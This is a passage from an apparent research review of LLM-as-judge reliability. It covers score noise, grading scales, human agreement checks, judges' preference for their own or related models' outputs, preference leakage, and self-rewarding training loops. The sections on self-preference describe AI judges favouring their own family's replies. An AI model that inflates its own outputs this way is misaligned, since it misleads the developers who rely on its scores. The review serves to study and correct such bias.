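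Majority voting raised accuracy by one to two and a half points. Turning sampling off made each judge give the same answer every time, right or wrong, but slightly lowered accuracy for all three.

These results give no sign that side-by-side comparisons are more repeatable than numerical scores, although the tasks differ too much to isolate the effect of the format. Comparisons are often proposed as an alternative because the judge doesn't have to apply a scale consistently. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Feng and colleagues in which leading judges failed to keep consistent preferences in roughly a quarter of difficult cases.

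Noise of this size matters less for averages over many texts. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, GPT-4o Mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as large as the typical difference between neighbours in the ranking. Preference pairs don't benefit from this averaging, because their order depends on two individual scores.

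### The scale, the wording and the version

Li and colleagues tested whether a scale's numerical range matters. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o, rated 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The figures below are intraclass correlations, which fall when two sets of ratings differ in level or order.

| Comparison with the average human rating | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
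|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models, all items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4o alone, all items | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Average of six models, MT-Bench only | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues' results for the 0–10 scale are mixed, although they conclude that it is consistently the weakest choice. It did best on MT-Bench, the benchmark closest to dialogue. When they repeated the test with two models at four temperatures, it came last in only five of the eight combinations. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so differences of this size could easily change with another sample. The measure also penalises a judge that is uniformly too generous, which doesn't affect the order within a pair. These results are at most a mild argument against scoring friction interventions out of ten.

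Judges' scores differed across scales even after rescaling. If a judge had kept the same opinion on every scale, its rescaled scores would agree perfectly. GPT-4o's agreement with itself across the three scales was 0.82 on MT-Bench. On ToxiGen, where judges rate how toxic a statement is, the average for the six models was 0.95. Scores for open-ended writing therefore depend on the developer's choice of scale more than toxicity ratings do.

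*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preregistered single-author study, had twelve models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. On the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national school exam, the average scores of the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, but their correlations with human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness, so a developer who checked only correlation wouldn't notice them.

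Rewording the grading instructions also changed which judges were strict. In Portuguese, about 95% of pairs of judges kept their order of strictness, compared with 78% in English. All five switches between model versions shifted the scores, by up to 133 points.

Changes in how strictly the model scores are mostly harmless for preference pairs, because they shift both scores in a pair by about the same amount. They would matter if a developer scored half the candidates before a model update and half afterwards.

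### What the remedies gain

Averaging repeated scores reliably reduces noise. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two scores were enough to reach a dependability of 0.80. Dependability measures how closely a judge's scores would match if it graded the essays again. Yet the averages were less accurate than a second trained human grader on the Portuguese essays and on three of the four English sets.

Another remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared such averages with the single most likely rating and found the averages more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

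The gain from weighted averages is easiest to see when scores bunch together. Suppose a judge gives one intervention a 70% chance of an 8, 20% of a 9 and 10% of a 7, and another a 70% chance of an 8, 5% of a 9 and 25% of a 7. The most likely rating is 8 for both, but the weighted averages are 8.1 and 7.8, so a pipeline can rank the pair instead of discarding it as a tie. With weighted averages, judges also did better without step-by-step reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. A likely reason is that after reasoning toward a score, a model puts nearly all the probability on it, which leaves little to average.

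Anchored rubrics describe what each score means. For instance, a 3 might be for a generic request to double-check, and an 8 for naming the disputed belief without giving the answer. These rubrics should help a judge use the scale more evenly, but they don't remove differences between judges. Sunkavalli's judges were 219 points apart even though they all used the exam's official criteria.

Calibrating on texts that people have already scored corrects a judge's strictness more directly. Between 30 and 100 essays were enough for most of the possible improvement. In the worst case, calibration cut the share of students wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. However, it did not remove each judge's particular disagreements with people, and only those can change which text in a pair scores higher.

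Sunkavalli also found that scoring each quality of an essay in a separate call halved the halo effect. This is the error in which a model's general impression tends to affect every mark when it scores several qualities at once. The friction pipeline could similarly give GPT-4o the interventions again in a separate call, in random order and without the "preferred" label. This would show whether GPT-4o can identify the better intervention unaided, though the judge still wouldn't be independent of the generator.

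### Two annotators and a hundred pairs

Nath and colleagues checked GPT-4o's preferences with two annotators, both male undergraduates fluent in English. From each of 50 randomly chosen pairs of interventions per task, the annotators chose the one that would better prompt the participants to reflect and make progress without giving them the solution. Cohen's kappa was 0.92 on DeliData and 0.58 on the Weights Task, whose sample mixed original and simulated conversations.

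The formula for kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

- p_o is the share of pairs on which the raters agree.
- p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each makes each choice.

If both raters choose each option half the time, chance agreement is 50%. A kappa of 0.92 then means they agreed on 96% of pairs (48 of 50), and a kappa of 0.58 means they agreed on 79% (about 40 of 50). If both raters instead favored the same option, each choosing it 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 82%, and a kappa of 0.58 would mean agreement on 92% of pairs.

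It is unclear whether the figures measure the annotators' agreement with each other or with GPT-4o. The wording suggests agreement with each other. Nath and colleagues write in an appendix that the annotators usually agreed on a clear winner, and in their later paper they attribute the same two figures to "strong annotator agreement". But the original paper calls the figures average kappas. Two annotators produce only one kappa per task, whereas comparing each annotator with GPT-4o would produce two, which could be averaged. Nath and colleagues also take the figures as evidence that GPT-4o's preferences match human judgment.

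This ambiguity matters because two annotators can agree with each other on 48 of 50 pairs and still both disagree with GPT-4o on many of them. Neither account of the check gives the share of pairs on which an annotator chose the intervention GPT-4o preferred, which would measure agreement with GPT-4o directly.

Even a known match rate would be imprecise with 50 pairs. The table shows 95% intervals (calculated by Wilson's method) for several possible results.

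| Matches with GPT-4o | Match rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

With 45 matches, people might reject anywhere from 4% to 21% of GPT-4o's choices. At those rates, between about 250 and 1,300 of the 6,238 DeliData pairs would be in the wrong order. Checking four times as many pairs would roughly halve the width of the interval, but the two undergraduates would be no more representative of the people who might use such a system.

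The higher kappa on DeliData fits the wider score gap there, since pairs that differ more in quality should be easier to judge. But the two tasks differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't establish that the gap measures quality. Length may have affected agreement on the Weights Task, where the preferred interventions in the simulated data are a third longer than the dispreferred ones. Anyone who favoured the longer text would often agree with GPT-4o. On DeliData, the average lengths are equal, so length is unlikely to explain the strong agreement.

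The annotators agreed much less about what made an intervention good. They rated each one from 1 to 5 for its reasoning, its specificity and how thought-provoking it was. When Nath and colleagues grouped these ratings into negative, neutral and positive, kappa was 0.205 on DeliData and 0.004 on the Weights Task. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.276 on DeliData and −0.265 on the Weights Task, where the negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

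Nath and colleagues suggest that annotators may recognise the better intervention without knowing why it is better. They also question the qualities they adapted from other evaluations of language models. Those evaluations often reward detail, but extra detail can be redundant in a conversation among people who already share the context. Either way, the check gives some support to the choice of the better intervention and almost none to numerical scores for qualities such as "thought-provoking".

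The annotators judged interventions, but they were not asked whether the participants really held the contradictory beliefs that GPT-4o had described. People did label friction in the original Weights Task recordings, with a kappa of 0.632 between their initial and final annotations, but those labels concern remarks that participants actually made, not GPT-4o's frictive states. If GPT-4o mislabeled a state and both interventions addressed the wrong disagreement, the error could therefore pass through the whole pipeline, including the human check.

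### When judges agree with one another

Asking more models would be a cheaper check. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether agreement among models can stand in for agreement with people. One of their two datasets contains 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people. Five models, including GPT-4, rated the same answers. The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

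| Criterion | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality (whether the answer meets stated requirements) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

The paper classes the first two criteria as subjective. On these, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high as people's agreement with one another. The models evidently shared a standard that differed partly from the human one. On task quality, where a rater can check the requirements, agreement between models and people rose to 88% of the level among people.

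The second dataset consists of medical advice in three Indian languages. The models compared these answers side by side as well as scoring them. Over 2,430 pairs, they still agreed with each other (kappa 0.445) much more than with people (kappa 0.128).

Mukherjee and colleagues were careful to compare like with like. The average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's rating, so a judge correlates better with it. On task quality, the models' correlation with people rises from 0.418 to 0.519 when the target is the average of all three raters. Averaging also raises the figure of 0.853 from the scale experiment by Li and colleagues, which compares the average of six models with the average of twelve people. Agreement between one model and one person would be lower.

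Using a panel of model judges reduces the noise in the scores but moves them towards the standard that the models share. The next table shows how closely the scores from panels of different sizes correlate with the average of two people's scores, with a third person's result for comparison. The correlations are converted from angles that Mukherjee and colleagues report, and the column for an unlimited panel is their extrapolation.

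| Criterion | One model | Two models | Five models | Unlimited panel | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Two models are enough to match a person on task quality. No number of these models would quite match a person on the other two criteria, although the gap for hallucinations is tiny.

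Fine-tuning judges on human labels for the medical data made them use more of the scale but did not bring their ratings much closer to people's. The best result came from a fine-tuned judge whose prompt included examples with human ratings, but its ratings had a correlation of only 0.184 with people's. The experiment used a single family of models.

The gap ranged from large in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu, and only one criterion had checkable answers, so the figures may not apply to English dialogue. The distinction between checkable and subjective criteria probably still applies, and a friction intervention involves both. A rater can check whether the intervention names the right block and avoids giving the answer, and a second model could reasonably help with that. Judging whether it would make a particular group think again is much more subjective, so a second model's approval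 would add little there without more human ratings to compare it with.

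## Whether judges favour their own model family

A judge that ranks its own replies first may be biased, or its replies may be the best. To tell which, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from that judge. Most studies with such a measure find some favouritism towards the judge's own replies or those of related models. The size of the effect varies widely, and one check found none.

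A judge's bias towards its own model family matters mainly when it compares different models, as in the final test of a self-rewarding pipeline. When the same model wrote both responses in a pair, a constant bonus raises both scores equally and cancels out.

### Why the obvious comparison misleads

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge one another's replies in pairs. They defined a judge's support for a family as the family's average score from that judge, with a win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. One test of bias is whether a judge supports its own family more than the others. A better test is whether a family gets more support from its own judge than from the other judges. The table gives both comparisons in percent.

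| Family | Own judge's support | Same judge's support for other families | Difference | Other judges' support for this family | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 16.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 48.6 | 5.7 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 50.1 | −0.4 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

(Small mismatches are due to rounding.)

When judges scored the same replies, the Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 points more than other judges did. Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair, but the other judges also rated Qwen's replies highly and Yi's poorly. That comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' general ability, so it mostly measured quality.

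A judge that rates its own replies higher than people do may be lenient with all replies, not just its own. A sound design therefore must account for both the quality of the replies and the judge's leniency.

### Human ratings as the standard

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected replies from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained annotators rated each of the 5,364 replies on six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness, and the same nine models then rated them too. A regression splits each model's rating into parts:

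$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own reply}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{relative's reply}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

- S̃ is the rating from judge j, and S is the average human rating of the same reply.
- α is a constant, and δ_j is the judge's general leniency or strictness.
- β_j measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings.
- γ_j is self-preference, the extra score that the judge gives its own replies.
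- λ_F is family preference, the extra score it gives other models in its family F.
- η_d allows for differences between the six qualities, and ε is the remaining error.

The terms in square brackets equal 1 when the description applies and 0 otherwise.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave their own replies higher scores than the human ratings would predict. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own replies lower than predicted, especially for faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

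Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured a small self-preference of about 0.02, on ratings that mostly averaged between 0.90 and 1.0. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, the difference equals about 0.2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, much less than the noise in a single score. It could still reverse a ranking, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart.

The human ratings were also noisy. All three annotators agreed on 81% of items, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, partly because most ratings were high. Controlling for noisy ratings removes only part of the real difference in quality, and the rest can look like favouritism. The main results still held when ratings from another model family replaced the human ones, and when the regression controlled for length. Removing the two weakest generators made the estimates slightly smaller.

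### A vote by other models

Models can supply the standard more cheaply. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as "gold" judges and tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 500 examples from each of three datasets. Its DBG score is the share of comparisons a judge awards to its own responses minus the share the gold judges award to those responses.

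Correcting for the gold judges' preferences can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5 72B slightly underrated its own replies against those of Llama 3.1 70B, choosing them in 52.3% of comparisons while the gold judges chose them in 54.5%. Compared only with the Llama judge, which chose Qwen's replies in 50.0%, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself.

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger judges are less biased. When Qwen2.5 models of different sizes compared their own replies with those of Llama 3.1 70B, the DBG score was 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Poor judging ability could explain much of that difference. Suppose the gold judges prefer the 0.5-billion-parameter model's replies in 5% of comparisons. If that model judged at random, it would prefer its own replies in 50%, for a DBG score of 45 points without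 any favouritism.

The DBG scores for larger models are hard to distinguish from zero. If a judge and the gold vote disagree on a quarter of 500 examples, the standard error of the score is about two points. The gold vote matched human choices on 74 of 100 examples, although the overall win rates were close (66% and 63%).

### Checkable answers

For mathematics problems, researchers can compare each answer with a known solution instead of relying on a vote. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each containing one of its own, and only one answer in each pair is right. If its own answer is right in 70 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in those 70 and ten others, it favours itself 80% of the time but makes only ten errors in its own favour.

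*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) took this approach and, according to Awuni and colleagues, found that some of the apparent self-preference reflected answers that really were better. The same check isn't available for friction interventions because they have no answer key.

### Every judge rates every generator

Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 verdicts: 194 prompts, six pairings of families, two presentation orders and four judges. No judge rated its own text, so the effect comes only from family. The average bonus for a judge's own family was 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4), and it stayed positive in all 72 variations of the analysis. However, it depended partly on one judge, Qwen, and fell to 3.7 points when Qwen was excluded.

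To account for differences in quality, two annotators compared 400 pairs of replies without knowing which models had written them. They agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 were usable. In those 248, sharing a family with the judge raised a reply's odds of winning by about 45% before controlling for the annotators' verdict and 47% after. This is good evidence that the judges' preference for their own family was not just a response to better writing, though agreement between the annotators was moderate (kappa 0.48).

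Swapping the order of the replies also reversed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for Gemma. Awuni and colleagues counted these reversals as ties, which removes the effect of order but also makes any real preference look smaller. The family bonus was 21.1 points among pairs with a consistent winner, but this isn't a corrected estimate because some judges contributed far more of those pairs than others.

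Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested self-preference in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models, two from each of four developers, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues calculated

$$D = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j$$

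- r_j is the rank that the answer's own model j gave it, where 1 is best.
- r_k is the rank that another judge k gave the same answer.
- D is positive if the model ranked its own answer higher than the other seven judges did on average.

All eight judges favoured their own answers by an average of 1.22 places. This is equivalent to beating 1.22 more of the seven competitors, or about 17 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons.

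The same models played a doctor in 200 simulated consultations, the closest of these tests to group dialogue. Self-preference there was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, or eight to nine points. It didn't clearly change as the number of turns the judges saw rose from two to eight.

This study measured self-preference by comparing a model's score for its own answer with scores from seven other models, rather than with human scores. If a model correctly scored its own answer higher for a strength the others missed, the difference would count as bias. One of the seven outside judges also came from the same developer as the model that wrote the answer, so any family preference would make the measured self-preference slightly too small.

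*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports that judges were modestly less likely to call a reply unacceptable if it came from their own family, after controlling for each judge's strictness and each generator's failure rate. The three families had only one model each (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4), so this result may reflect self-preference rather than family preference.

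### Where the findings conflict

Mukherjee and colleagues also looked for favouritism in their medical-advice dataset and found none. Three models had written the advice, and two of them also served as judges. For each answer, they measured how far a judge's score was from that judge's average for the three answers to the same question. They then subtracted the corresponding figures for humans and for the other judges. No family's effect exceeded 0.035 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, an effect of that size shifts a head-to-head comparison by about one percentage point.

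| Study | Standard of quality | Self-preference | Family preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Human ratings | GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 0.02 | GPT and Claude, but not Llama or Mistral |
| Chen and colleagues | Vote by three models | Large in small models, about 2 points in large ones | Not measured |
| Awuni and colleagues | Other judges, with a human check | Not measured | All four families, 3.4 to 8.4 points |
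| Ansari and colleagues | Other judges | All eight models, equivalent to 8 to 17 points | Not separated |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Human ratings and other judges | None found | None found |

The findings for Llama conflict less than they seem to. Awuni and colleagues found their smallest bonus for Llama, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.0 points. When they repeated the test with smaller judges at higher numerical precision, the Llama interval started at zero. The method may also matter, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues' judges rated each reply on a scale, while Awuni and colleagues' judges compared two replies. A slight preference can decide a close comparison but be too weak to change a rating by a whole point.

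Mukherjee and colleagues' null result is harder to reconcile with the others. It covers only a few judges and languages, and judges' scores on this dataset had an average correlation of only about 0.09 with people's. But a noisy judge can still be biased, and they controlled for both human ratings and the other judges' scores. Their result is a reason not to assume that every related judge is biased on every task.

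Evidence from judges that handle images is also mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports positive self-preference scores for every model tested, although GPT-4o's was relatively low. Among Qwen-based models, nine of the 12 scores between different models were positive. If positive and negative scores were equally likely, nine or more positives would occur about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of family preference.

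### What could cause the preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) argue that models prefer their own text because they can recognise it. This can't directly explain family preference in the test by Awuni and colleagues, where no judge saw its own text. Ansari and colleagues also found that telling judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.094 places. If knowing the author were the main cause, the labels should have increased self-preference.

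Familiar wording is a better-supported explanation. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each reply was to each judge. Judges gave the average token a probability of about 50% in replies from their own family, compared with 25% in replies from other families. Sharing a family with the judge raised a reply's odds of winning by 35% before the analysis accounted for predictability, and by 12% afterwards.

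This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bonus, because good writing may be both more predictable and more deserving of a high score. A test would need to change how predictable a reply is without changing its quality. If familiarity is a cause, this part of the bias doesn't necessarily cancel when the two replies in a pair are compared.

Shared training data could produce the familiarity. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations, after which their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points. For comparison, the paper gives two conflicting pairs of scores for the same model names, 10.5 and 2.1 or 6.1 and 7.6. Both models scored lower after the shared training whichever pair is correct, but some of the differences are within sampling error. The shared training may also have made the two models favour each other over other models, which a comparison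 between only these two would not reveal.

Chen and colleagues also measured attention, the weight that a network gives to each part of its input, in two Llama models. Each model gave its own replies more attention than the other model gave them. This pattern occurs alongside self-preference, but they did not test whether changing the attention would change the verdicts.

### Preference leakage

The closest available test of one-pass self-rewarding measures preference leakage, a judge's bias towards models trained on data from itself or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The same three models then compared the students' replies to two sets of chatbot questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

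On AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4o chose the student trained on its own answers over Gemini's student in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini chose GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the mean of the two, 45.95%. The same calculation for Gemini and its student gives 16.9%. The preference leakage score is the average of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

| Judges and their students | Student based on Mistral 7B | Student based on Qwen2.5 14B |
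|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These scores, averaged over the two sets of questions, show how much the verdict depends on the choice of judge, but not which judge is right. Three annotators therefore compared the students' replies to 100 questions. Gemini showed the strongest bias towards its own student relative to the annotators' majority verdicts, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama also mean that leakage does not always occur when the same model generates the data and judges the result.

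In Li and colleagues' tests with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage generally fell as the generator and the judge became less closely related.

| Relation between the judge and the generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The generator had trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

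Choosing another model from the same developer therefore reduces leakage but does not reliably remove it. The lowest figure may slightly understate the leakage, because the judges from a different series were also older and probably weaker, and noisier verdicts would show less of any preference.

The leakage score also depended heavily on the training method. Fine-tuning the student directly on a generator's answers gave the 23.6% score. Training it with DPO on the generator's choices between two replies gave 5.2%. Giving an untrained student four of the generator's answers as examples produced no leakage (−2.7%).

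The Colorado State pipeline falls between these cases, because GPT-4o both wrote the interventions and ranked them. DPO contrasts two texts in a similar style, so it should teach that style less strongly than training the student to copy the texts would. But if a developer first fine-tunes the student on the preferred interventions, the 23.6% figure may be the better guide. Neither figure comes from dialogue among several people.

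Other results suggest that friction interventions are vulnerable to leakage. It was lowest for mathematical questions and higher for subjective tasks such as writing. The smallest student models showed the most leakage, perhaps because they learn surface habits more easily than content. When Li and colleagues mixed synthetic and human answers, leakage rose with the synthetic share, and they found no safe threshold.

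The judges did not seem to recognise the students they were favouring. When asked to identify their own students' replies, they did about as well as chance or worse, with accuracies between 30% and 53%. Yet a small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Training had left detectable differences in the text, so a judge could respond to them without identifying their source.

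### What reduces the bias

Researchers have tried changing the text, the judge's instructions and the final scores. The table uses three measures, so only rows that share a measure are comparable. Error bias is how often the judge wrongly picks the favoured model's reply minus how often it wrongly rejects it. Li and colleagues calculated it from human-labelled comparisons involving GPT-4 and models trained on its outputs.

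| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove distinctive style, GPT-4o and Gemini students | Leakage score | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Remove distinctive style, Llama and Gemini students | Leakage score | 18.8% | 14.6% |
| Rewrite both replies in one style, Llama 3.1 8B | DBG score | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Rewrite both replies in one style, Qwen2.5 7B | DBG score | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Tell the judge to be impartial | Error bias | 17.8 | 18.3 |
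| Paraphrase the text | Error bias | 17.8 | 18.7 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | Error bias | 17.8 | 15.6 |
| Apply one correction to all verdicts | Error bias | 17.8 | 20.7 |
| Correct each verdict using similar labelled cases | Error bias | 17.8 | 7.3 |

Rewriting had inconsistent effects. Removing style nearly halved leakage in one comparison by Li and colleagues, and removing formatting worked almost as well (9.8%). Replacing individual words and phrases helped less, with leakage scores of 11.2% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 18.2% for Llama and Gemini. General paraphrasing did not help in the test against human labels. For friction interventions, rewriting could also change what the judge is supposed to assess, since a blunt question and a tactful one may affect a group differently.

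Instructions did little to reduce self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found it both with and without a grading rubric, even though the answers were already anonymous. The best correction in the table needs labelled cases that resemble the new ones. Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose subtracting estimates of self-preference and family preference from a judge's scores, but those estimates require human ratings. These methods reduce the number of human labels a developer needs, but they still require some.

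A judge from another model family avoids the most direct form of self-preference. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model from the same family corrected only a fraction of the first judge's errors, and the best model to use from another family depended on the type of bias. This is some indirect support for using another family, but the errors came from pressures such as a user's stated opinion, so the result may not carry over to self-preference.

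Using a panel of judges dilutes the bonus that any one judge gives its own model family. If one of four judges adds 6.7 points for a model from its own family and the others add nothing, the panel's average rises by about 1.7 points. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed when they replaced a balanced panel with one in which a single judge came from the same family as one of the two candidates. Some of those changes probably came from unstable judges rather than favouritism. A panel made up only of Gemma judges disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, largely because Gemma tended to choose whichever reply came first.

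How well a mixed panel of judges offsets family bias depends on which models are being compared. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to comment on stories, then used a larger model from each family as a judge. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the majority decided. When the panel compares a trained Gemma model with the original, any bonus the Gemma judge gives its own family applies to both and largely cancels. When it compares the trained model with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or a model from an unrelated developer, the bonus may not cancel. Stahl and colleagues also had people evaluate the feedback, which provides a check independent of the panel.

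## What happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own scores

In iterative self-rewarding, each round of training changes the judge as well as the generator. Most published experiments stop after three or four rounds. Replies usually improve in the first round, but later rounds sometimes undo the gain. In some longer reinforcement-learning runs, accuracy eventually collapsed.

### The original experiment

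Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 2 70B. M₁ had trained only on the seed data, M₂ had also trained on one round of self-scored pairs, and M₃ had trained on two rounds.

The grading examples in the seed data relied indirectly on human rankings of replies in the public dataset Open Assistant. The dataset has no scores or justifications, so a version of Llama trained only on the instruction examples wrote both for each reply. Yuan and colleagues kept the gradings whose order matched the human ranking. They also discarded some of the gradings with a score of 4, because the model gave that score most often.

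Under the judge prompt, a response earns up to five points, one each for relevance, covering much of the question, answering usefully, replying clearly in the manner of an AI assistant, and showing expert quality without padding. Before it had seen any grading examples, the model ranked 65.1% of pairs in the same order as humans with this prompt, but only 26.6% with a prompt that described five levels of quality. With the second prompt, its scores also had a slightly negative correlation with the human rankings.

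Each round paired the best- and worst-scoring of four replies to a request. M₁ supplied 3,964 pairs and M₂ supplied 6,942.

| | M₁ (seed data) | M₂ (one round) | M₃ (two rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Pairs judged in the human order | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average reply length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
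| Accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

GPT-4 judged the replies in both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so the main reported gains rest on a language model's judgments. Yuan and colleagues also compared replies to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found a growing advantage over the baseline, which supports GPT-4's ranking. However, M₃'s replies were more than twice as long as M₁'s, and length can bias both human and model judgments.

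The judging results give only weak evidence that a model becomes a better judge by learning to write. Training on grading examples had already raised accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added three percentage points. The test covered only about 190 instructions, so some of that rise could be chance.

The loop depended on both the grading examples and the dispreferred replies. Without the grading examples, scores typically converged on 4, which left so many ties that the first round produced only 541 usable pairs. Yuan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on 11,254 replies that it had given full marks, with no dispreferred replies for contrast. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

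Yuan and colleagues decided when to stop training by having an outside model, Claude 2, compare successive checkpoints on 253 validation requests.

### Training the judge as well

The preference pairs in this loop train the model to write responses, and any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a judge that doesn't improve will eventually limit the generator's improvement. It adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares its own judgments.

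Wu and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven replies to each of 5,000 requests and graded every reply eleven times. For each request, they took the reply whose scores varied most. The model then compared pairs of its gradings of that reply, in both orders, and chose the more accurate one. The gradings that did best and worst in these comparisons formed a preference pair for training the judge. The first two rounds used these pairs and the usual pairs of replies, while the last two used only pairs of replies.

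The table compares this method with ordinary self-rewarding from the same starting point. The length-controlled win rate is AlpacaEval's estimated win rate, adjusted for the GPT-4 judge's preference for longer replies. Agreement is the share of pairs that the model ranked in the same order as humans did.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, self-rewarding | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
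| Agreement with people, meta-rewarding | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Length-controlled win rate, self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Length-controlled win rate, meta-rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

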